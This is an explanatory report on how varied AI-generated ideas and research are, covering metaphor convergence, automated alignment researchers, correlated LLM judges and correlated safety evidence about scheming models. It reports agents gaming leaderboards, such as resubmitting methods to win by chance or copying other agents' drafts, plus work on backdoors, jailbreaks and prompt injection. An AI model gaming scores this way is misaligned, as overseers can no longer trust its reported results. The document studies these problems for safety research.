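These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas would be. The original comparison used answers to unrelated requests, whose typical similarity was about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared different ideas from answers to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above roughly 0.7, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

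Counting the metaphors themselves is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 models 50 times for a metaphor about time and had an LLM label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all answers but only 1.9 among the 617 that gave one metaphor, 85% of which used a river. The overall figure is higher because 132 answers listed several metaphors, and five of the models produced most of those lists.

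Changing the prompt affected some measures much more than others. When the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of all the embeddings, a close relative of the Vendi score, rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, based on an LLM's labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The poet prompt may have changed the wording more than the ideas. However, the labelling LLM left more of the answers unclassified under the poet prompt, so the comparison of the number of ideas is uncertain.

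These results concern metaphors about time and may not apply to research proposals. People also often compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but stopped because they suspected that most of the submissions came from LLMs, so it is unclear whether the models are less varied than people. Still, the results suggest that a research team can't assume that 25 models will provide 25 independent sets of ideas.

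### Is AI narrowing science?

A model's repetitive answers won't necessarily make published science less varied, because researchers choose which ideas to pursue. Studies of published papers measure that variety more directly, but AI's role in those papers is harder to determine.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those whose research used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, measured by the spread of their embeddings. Follow-up work also involved 22% less engagement between scientists.

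Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plentiful data. This is plausible and fits the rush to NHANES and similar datasets. But papers selected for using the same kind of tool might well cover a narrower range of topics than the rest, even if AI changed nobody's choice of topic. Most of the papers predate chatbots, so the result mainly concerns using AI to analyse data, not to write papers or propose ideas.

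Safari and Babaei cite an apparently opposite result from another team's study of more than 32 million papers published up to 2019. Papers that used AI more tended to score higher on novelty and disruption. Both results could be true, because individual papers can become more unusual while the whole collection covers a narrower range. Safari and Babaei describe this pattern in an experiment by Doshi and Hauser on short stories. Readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had access to AI-generated ideas, but those stories were also more alike.

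In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi and colleagues looked for statistical signs of LLM-assisted writing in about two million papers from three preprint sites. After authors appeared to adopt an LLM, their output rose by about a third on one site and by more than half on the other two. These figures may exaggerate the LLM's effect, because authors may start using one when they already have several papers to write. After adoption, authors also cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and less-cited papers. This is evidence against the idea that LLMs simply send everyone to the same famous papers, but citing more varied work does not necessarily lead to more varied ideas.

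Safari and Babaei compared 5,433 articles from countries where English is not dominant with 8,414 others, all published in 44 information-systems journals from 2020 to 2025. Novelty scores in the first group fell by 0.176 standard deviations relative to the second, nearly closing an initial gap of 0.201. Among 1,079 authors who published both before and after the change, the relative fall was similar, at 0.142, but could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.104).

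Because Safari and Babaei scored each article relative to others from the same year, an overall fall would not show up. If d is an article's distance from earlier papers, its score is:

z = (d − yearly average) / yearly standard deviation

Suppose the average distance in 2022 is 0.060 and the standard deviation is 0.015. An article at 0.075 scores 1. Now suppose every distance has halved by 2025, so the average is 0.030 and the standard deviation is 0.0075. The equivalent article, at 0.0375, still scores 1. The average score is zero in both years, even though the 2025 articles are half as far from earlier work. This is why Safari and Babaei found a change of 0.000 in their simplest before-and-after comparison.

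Comparing every article with the same number of randomly chosen earlier papers would also remove the effect of a growing pool, but without forcing each year's average to zero.

### Solved problems in mathematics

Recent results in mathematics show that a large volume of AI output can contain many separate advances. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before the analysis appeared in early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

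Counting well-known problems avoids one weakness of counting papers. An AI system could not raise the total by inventing easy variations, because mathematicians had discussed these problems before anyone solved them. Solving the same problem twice doesn't raise the total either.

djbinder found no evidence that the AI systems relied on the single template of searching for counterexamples. A counterexample is one case that disproves a general claim, and a computer can sometimes find one by checking a huge number of candidates. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

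*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 21% (78 counterexamples among 372 problems), for the results OpenAI released on 6 October. The two samples differ but probably overlap, so the agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

The October release also shows how much a count depends on the unit. It contained 722 papers, almost twice the number of problems. OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved, which is about 234, and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counting papers therefore gives about three times as many results as counting full solutions.

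The number of methods is harder to establish. A low share of counterexamples rules out one template but not others, since hundreds of proofs could still use a handful of techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. The trick, and two papers that used it, turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". The two solutions might belong to one family if grouped by method, but Sauer called both "deeply creative" because the trick was so unexpected there.

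People also supplied much of the variety. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems that mathematicians had posed in many fields. The results show that AI can make progress on a wide range of questions, but not that it would come up with an equally wide range by itself.

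## How varied is the work of automated alignment researchers?

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers choose their own methods, so their output shows how varied AI agents' work is when people don't supply each idea. Two studies from 2026 measured that variety, and their findings seem to conflict on whether it helps.

### Nine agents on one problem

The agents in the April study worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The setup imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Wen and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents had to find a way to train the student well despite mistakes in the teacher's labels.

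The score is called the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

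Wen and colleagues gave each of these agents a different, deliberately vague direction. Anthropic mentions one agent told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and another told to think about reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents got no directions and made slower progress, but still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

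To measure variety, Claude sorted each agent's current idea into one of eleven method families, including data filtering, ensembles and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The researchers calculated the Shannon entropy across the agents at each step. Nine agents could cover at most nine families, so the maximum was log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If six agents were working on self-training and the other three were each in a different family, the entropy would be 1.45 bits, equivalent to 2.7 equally popular families.

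The team without directions soon narrowed to a few families of ideas, such as self-training, while the directed team's work stayed varied. In earlier development runs, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, but this did not solve the problem. The pool was heavily skewed towards self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew without removing it.

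Some of the methods the agents found do look like separate ideas. One estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong and corrected its labels, and scored 0.78. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the way the student already grouped similar texts (0.75). A third trained first on the examples the teacher was most confident about and then on everything (0.68). Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

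The comparison between the teams is limited because there was only one team of each kind, and the agents within a team shared their findings, so they were not nine independent trials. The directions may have helped because they were good suggestions rather than because they differed from one another. A third team whose nine agents all started from the same direction would have helped separate these explanations.

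### 1,601 methods for ten failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten known problems with language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, after four other agents had surveyed the published methods. Each copy proposed methods one at a time, trained a small model with each method for about 30 minutes, and shared the code and score with the other copies.

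Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If c₁ to cₙ are the fractions of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes on each benchmark, its overall score is their geometric mean:

(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, and one that leaves any one benchmark unimproved scores zero. Anthropic reports that the best scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored.

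The agents proposed 1,601 methods, but one family of training methods dominated the work on each failure. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the model's own answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. If the remaining methods for each failure all belonged to one other family, the effective number of families was 1.1 for sycophancy and 1.2 for power seeking.

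Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature on each failure, which the agents had just read. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents started with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it worked better.

People given the same problem can converge too. The study recruited 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best human idea for deception and the agents' best method shared a core mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, and cited some of the same papers. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures for which people proposed ideas. However, the agents could test and revise about 150 methods per failure, while the people could not revise their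 ideas.

Methods in the same family can still differ in ways that matter. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with restrictions on what the agents could try:

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unmodified public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
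| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

The unrestricted winner also trained the model to match a copy of itself, but it first adjusted the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic. A count by training method would miss this addition, which may explain much of the rise from 18.7% to 26.4%, though with one run per row, some of the difference could be chance. So the sycophancy methods varied, but they did not amount to more than 200 separate ideas. Some of the runs that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating only repeated an earlier method to try to get a higher score by chance.

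### Did variety matter in August?

Chen and colleagues conclude that how widely the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did. They sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families from its own literature, then calculated the entropy over a moving window of 41 methods. To compare failures with different numbers of families, K, they divided by the maximum:

evenness = H / log₂ K

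Evenness stayed near 0.5 on average and drifted down slightly, while the best score kept rising. With eight families, an evenness of 0.5 corresponds to 1.5 bits of entropy, the same as about 2.8 equally common families.

This is weak evidence that variety is unimportant. The best score so far can never fall, whatever happens to variety. The agents also made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of a run, when they were exploring most widely. That could mean exploration is productive, or simply that the first improvements are the easiest to find.

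Comparing the failures does not settle whether continued exploration improved scores either, because the failures differ so much in difficulty. The agents kept exploring to the end on privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking, and settled on one mechanism partway through most of the others. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another edition of the same report, gives best scores of 57%, 40% and 96% for those three, and scores from 26% to 82% for the other seven.

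An experiment on jailbreaks is more informative because Chen and colleagues deliberately varied the starting ideas. They ran seven teams of five agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents got no human idea; in the second, all five got the same human idea; and in the third, each got a different one. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured entropy over a window of eleven methods.

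Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits of entropy (3.7 effective families), compared with 1.5 bits (2.8 effective families) for teams with a shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits (1.3 effective families), close to the 0.44 bits of a window with ten methods from one family and one from another. No kind of team clearly outperformed the others, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

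### Why directions helped in April but not in August

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | One open problem with few strong methods | Ten failures with an established literature |
| Agents | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 per failure |
| Time | 800 agent-hours | At most 240 agent-hours per failure |
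| Starting point | A vague direction for each agent | A shared survey, plus complete human proposals in some runs |
| Method families | Eleven general ones | Seven to ten for each failure |
| What the entropy compares | All the agents at one moment | Successive methods from a team |
| Teams of each kind | One | Seven in the jailbreak experiment |

The most important difference is probably that the directions kept the April agents apart, while the ideas given to the August agents kept them apart only briefly. The August experiment shows that a varied start didn't help when the variety soon disappeared, but not what would have happened if the agents had stayed apart.

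How specific the starting point was may explain why the variety lasted in one study and not the other. The August agents received a complete proposal with instructions to implement it faithfully, improve it, and abandon it if something else clearly worked better. They could also see on the leaderboard what was working for others. An agent with only a vague direction can change its method many times and still follow it. Wen and colleagues found during development that specific ideas written in advance led to much worse results than vague directions.

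The problems also differed in how well published methods already worked. An agent working on jailbreaks could read about methods that worked fairly well and refine them, so it had less to gain from exploring elsewhere. On Wen and colleagues' problem, the four published methods they tuned had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so copying the literature was a poor strategy.

*FML-bench* (2026), a controlled comparison of six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, provides outside evidence for this explanation. Always building on the best result so far tended to work better when improvements were plentiful, while broader search tended to work better when they were rare. Across all tasks, an agent's final performance was associated with early convergence but not with the variety of its solutions.

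An earlier paper on the same benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), found that agents using the same language model tended to do better if they explored more widely. But it compared complete systems, including The AI Scientist and Claude Code, which also differ in many other ways. The later comparison gave all the agents the same tools for running experiments, so it is better evidence about search strategy.

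Communication between agents may also make their work less varied. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an analysis of more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, attributes the loss of variety mainly to how agents are connected and influence one another, rather than to a weakness of the underlying model. Isolating the agents could lower their scores, though. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a sycophancy run, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but they caution that repeated runs under the same conditions differ by more than this. The experiment compared only scores, so it is unclear whether the isolated agents came up with more varied methods.

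### Asking for surprising methods

Chen and colleagues also tried to make the agents more original. They had LLM judges rate each idea from 1 to 100 for dissimilarity, which is how far the idea is from existing methods, and for surprise, which is how unlikely it is that a researcher who knows the literature would think of it. A method can be unlike anything published and still be an obvious thing to try, so the two scores can differ.

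Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 judged the ideas. Each model rated every idea twice, and the researchers averaged the six ratings. The judges had to search the web and name the papers they compared each idea with. They also had to ignore new applications and rate only the core training mechanism, so a known method applied to a new alignment failure should get a low score. A change of dataset or an added term belongs in the 21–40 band for dissimilarity.

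The researchers then repeated the sycophancy and power-seeking runs with a filter. An agent could train a model only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated its proposal above 60 for surprise. Agents could resubmit any number of times.

| | Human ideas | Winner without the filter | Winner with the filter | Benchmark score with the filter | Behaviour in audits with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36 | 39 | 64 | Higher | Worse |
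| Power seeking | 41 | 42 | 66 | About the same | Much better |

The first three columns of numbers are novelty scores. The audits used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks with the model being tested, and a judge rates the worst behaviour. On sycophancy, the more novel method did only slightly better in the audits than no training, even though it scored higher on the benchmark than the conventional winner.

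The filter practically guaranteed a rise in novelty, so the rise is less impressive than it looks. Sonnet 5 decided which proposals could enter and was also one of the three judges that rated the winners. An agent that can keep resubmitting may also learn to describe a method in a way that the judge rates as surprising. The more notable result is that the agents still found methods that worked as well on the benchmarks after the filter had ruled out their usual choices.

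The judges, like the agents, are all Claude models, and Opus 4.8 rated ideas from other copies of itself. If Claude models tend to overlook the same older papers, or to be impressed by the same kinds of combination, using six ratings will not correct the error, and the ratings would be a poor guide to whether specialists find an idea new. Human experts or models from other developers could check this by rating the same ideas without knowing where they came from.

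### Do the methods work elsewhere?

Transfer to new data or models is a useful test of whether a method contains a general idea. This test is especially important for automated research, because agents try so many methods that some will happen to fit the quirks of a particular test. The April agents could submit unlimited solutions and see the score for each, so their score of 0.97 partly reflects repeated attempts at one test.

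Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

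A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' "most effective", but according to the technical report it was the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore does not show that the method that scored 0.97 fails at that scale. The tested method needs the larger model's own judgements, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they used too simple a way of extracting them.

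The August methods transferred better. For all ten failures, the leading method improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The earlier requirement that these methods improve several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential.

Chen and colleagues gave one team only a single benchmark for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for a model in the material it processes. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

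They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each working towards a different benchmark. Together the teams proposed 1,188 methods and tested 453. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. Each team made steady progress on its own leaderboard, but when the researchers tried each team's winning method on benchmarks that team had not worked towards, the average change was close to zero.

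Even with several benchmarks, the later refinements may add little. Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of two leaderboards, where a lower score means safer behaviour:

| | No training | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

On deception, the middle method did as well as the winner, and the worst one left the model less safe than no training. On prompt injection, the middle method improved safety by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. The exact pattern is uncertain with only four methods per failure, but here moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top seems to have added little safety.

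The capability checks can also miss some losses in capability. In the blog edition of the report, Chen and colleagues note that the winning methods reduced the model's instruction-following score on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These drops passed the check because it could reliably detect only larger ones, of about 11 to 13 points or more.

Agents can avoid the transfer problem by working directly on the model they are meant to improve. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The trial measured only the ten failures it targeted, so it does not show that Sonnet's version was almost as safe as the released model overall.

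More searching does not always bring more progress. In a week-long run on a model with 72 billion parameters, twelve agents found their best solution 80 hours before the end. None of the 112 later submissions, about half of the total, was better.

### Reading the output of a run

Measuring variety requires working out what the agents did, which is difficult. Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes three of its own runs in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each run used four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours and typically produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result.

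In the first run, the agents taught a model sets of artificial concepts. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work. The team then paused individual agents and asked them about their goals. One had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. The overall result was still reasonably good, but the agents had tried fewer different ideas than the number of submissions suggested.

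In the second run, the agents had to make a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger, survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests and eventually found a method that worked. The team considers this its most successful run, and suggests that the agents did better work because they could no longer improve their score. But the agents' descriptions became very hard to follow. In one title, an agent wrote that a result "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

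In the third run, the task was to provide evidence to support a blog post, and LLM judges scored each draft. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, and most edits affected only wording or sentence order.

Repeating a run did not bring much variety either. When the team reran the backdoor task, the agents again decided that the original test was too easy, built harder ones and tried equivalent strategies. When the team repeated the blog post task, it changed the model, the number of agents and the length of the run. Both sets of agents still chose the same main evidence, the share of changes to a particular piece of testing software that were written by Claude, although nobody had suggested it. Two repeats are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that ten runs may provide far fewer than ten independent searches.

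People can underestimate a run as well as overestimate it. The researcher had dismissed the second blog-post run entirely, but questioning the agents uncovered some real research. After a restart cleared its memory of the competition, one agent stopped resubmitting other agents' drafts and began collecting data from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

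The August study tried to make such checking easier. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a second AI system compared the paper with the code. The agents could not change the paper after seeing the result, so readers have a stable account of each method. But there were still 1,601 papers to read, and Chen and colleagues relied on Claude to sort them into families.

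## How much evidence do many similar results provide?

If ten runs amount to fewer than ten independent searches, their results provide less evidence than ten independent results would. Statisticians estimate the difference using the effective sample size, which is the number of independent results that would provide as much evidence as the correlated ones.

Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two studies have correlation r. The average of the n estimates then has an error with variance

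σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent studies would have an error with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, ten results count as 1.8 and a thousand count as 2.0. However many studies there are, m never exceeds 1/r.

| Correlation r | 10 results | 100 results | 1,000 results | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
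| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that they "tend to be remarkably low".

The formula assumes that all the studies are equally precise, that every pair has the same correlation, and that readers take a simple average. It also leaves out constant bias. If every study uses a test that overstates safety by the same amount, the average will overstate it by that amount too.

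The correlation here is between the studies' errors, so accurate studies can all agree and still be independent. When a trial is published twice, as some of the ondansetron trials were, the errors in the two reports have a correlation of 1, so the duplicate adds no evidence.

### How correlated are AI judges?

Nobody can measure r directly for a set of alignment papers, because that would require knowing which of them are wrong. Researchers have measured it for LLM judges on questions with known answers.

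*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLMs from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models provided as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. On the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

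Other panels show a similar pattern. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, whose reference answers came from GPT-4. At those correlations, a panel of any size would provide at most as much evidence as about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively.

The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes when each answer counted as right or wrong. When the aim was to reproduce the full spread of human answers, the same panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people.

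Estimates of r also depend on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more often than chance predicts if both pass easy questions and fail hard ones, even when nothing else connects them. Kohli checked for this by shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, judged by how much people disagreed about them. After shuffling, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty explained little of the original correlation.

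These were quick classification tasks, and the errors in research papers could be more or less correlated than this.

### Ten studies and one assumption

An average correlation poorly describes studies that share a single assumption. The studies may be nearly independent if the assumption is true and all worthless as evidence if it is false, so it is better to calculate the two cases separately.

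Suppose ten studies test whether an AI model is safe, and it passes all of them. A safe model would pass each study with probability 0.9, and an unsafe model with probability 0.3. If the studies are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so ten passes multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

Now suppose that all ten rest on an assumption that is 90% likely to be true, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If the assumption is false, every study gives a pass whether or not the model is safe. The probability of ten passes is then:

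- if the model is safe: 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.414
- if the model is unsafe: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.100

The odds are now about 4 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should still think there is a 19% chance that the model is unsafe. The ten studies provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

More passes can even make the case weaker:

| Studies, all giving a pass | Odds that the model is safe | Chance that it is unsafe |
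|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 4.6 to 1 | 18% |
| 4 | 6.4 to 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 4.1 to 1 | 19% |
| 20 | 2.1 to 1 | 32% |

Even a safe model would pass ten working tests in a row only 35% of the time, so ten straight passes are evidence that the tests would pass any model. They raise the probability that the assumption is false from 10% to 39%.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse the same effect in police line-ups. They assume that in a properly run line-up, witnesses pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that in a badly run line-up, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If just one line-up in 10,000 is badly run, ten witnesses who all pick the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do.

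A single failure can therefore be reassuring. After nine passes and one failure, the odds that the model is safe are about 2,800 to 1, because in this example a study can fail only if the assumption is true. If studies also failed 1% of the time when the assumption was false, the odds would be about 39 to 1, still far better than after ten passes.

The odds that the model is safe decline after four studies only because safe models sometimes fail. If safe models always passed working tests, the odds would rise to 10 to 1 and stay there. Even a thousand passes would leave a 9% chance that the model is unsafe, and only evidence about the assumption could reduce that chance.

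### How sound papers can add up to a wrong conclusion

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, apply this reasoning to automated alignment research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

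They identify three sources of correlated uncertainty:

- **Agents** may share weights, training data and the biases of the reward model that trained them.
- **Human reviewers** may share blind spots. Training agents to satisfy reviewers then makes the remaining errors more likely to be ones that reviewers miss.
- **The research process** may rely on the same methods, concepts and assumptions throughout.

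In one of their examples, an agent produces ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Each paper can be correct about how certain its own conclusion is. The mistake is to combine the papers as if their uncertainties were independent, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time won't find it.

The volume of research makes such mistakes harder to see. Ten papers form 45 pairs to check, but a thousand form 499,500. Checking every pair would not be enough, because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated. Suppose papers A and B each have an independent 50% chance of being wrong, and C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. No pair is correlated, but all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent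 papers would be.

The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, the results of all the papers that treated this as out of scope may stop holding at the same time.

In most sciences, later work would eventually expose such an error, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone noticed. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this but do not measure how correlated alignment papers are. The August study of automated researchers found a narrow range of methods, which makes a high correlation plausible, though similar methods do not necessarily produce similar errors.

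### Can ordinary science catch the problem?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He argues that much alignment research resembles "normal science", such as biology or physics, in which researchers run experiments and test their interpretations of the results with further predictions. In his view, people have a good record of evaluating such work, and companies have strong incentives to solve the same evaluation problems in other fields. Automated empirical research could then help improve the methods for evaluating the rest of alignment research.

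The worked example supports part of this argument. Suppose an experiment tests the shared assumption directly and raises its probability from 90% to 99%. The chance that the model is unsafe after ten passes then falls from 19% to 2.7%. If the assumption were left untested, ten more passes would instead raise that chance from 19% to 32%. Researchers who look for their shared assumptions and test them can therefore avoid much of the problem.

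Some assumptions are hard to test in time. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they have to infer how it would behave from safer tests. The assumption they most need to check is that this inference is reliable.

Carlsmith accepts a similar limit. He is less confident about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, and he counts a safety case as partly conceptual because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence. He therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest, since his optimism mainly concerns individual experiments and the failure they describe can happen even after every experiment has been evaluated correctly.

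### Human research is correlated too

People also make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined 28 panels of experts who had estimated quantities with known values. They measured how often the experts in a panel erred in the same direction, too high or too low. In a panel of eight for a nuclear-safety study, the average correlation was 0.55, which makes the eight worth about 1.6 independent experts. A statistical test rejected independence in about half of the panels. The other panels tended to have fewer test questions, so some may have had too little data to reveal a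 correlation.

Kohli compared people with LLMs on the same questions. Ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. By the effective sample size formula, the correlations are about 0.08 to 0.16 among people and 0.33 to 0.39 among the models. However, the comparison favors people because the majority human answer counted as correct, so the test could not detect a mistake that most people share.

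The reply is therefore right that human research is correlated, perhaps more than these figures suggest. That is a reason to be more cautious about large bodies of human research as well, but it doesn't make a safety assessment based on AI research more reliable.

### Do varied replications help?

Many similar results can provide more evidence if the studies vary whatever causes their shared errors. Using different AI models seems to help only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 configurations of LLM judges to check product data, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those rates, 20 judges from one family would provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent judges, and 20 from different families as much as 2.7. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different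 developers.

Repeating a data analysis with several agents can produce more variety. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a range of methods as teams of human researchers given the same data, and Claude Code ran almost three times as many analyses as Codex.

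Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, found less variety when 150 Claude agents analysed stock-market data. Every agent measured change over time by fitting a trend line. None used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the trend line. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, many switched to the methods in them. Their estimates became more alike, but mostly through imitation, so the new agreement was not extra evidence.

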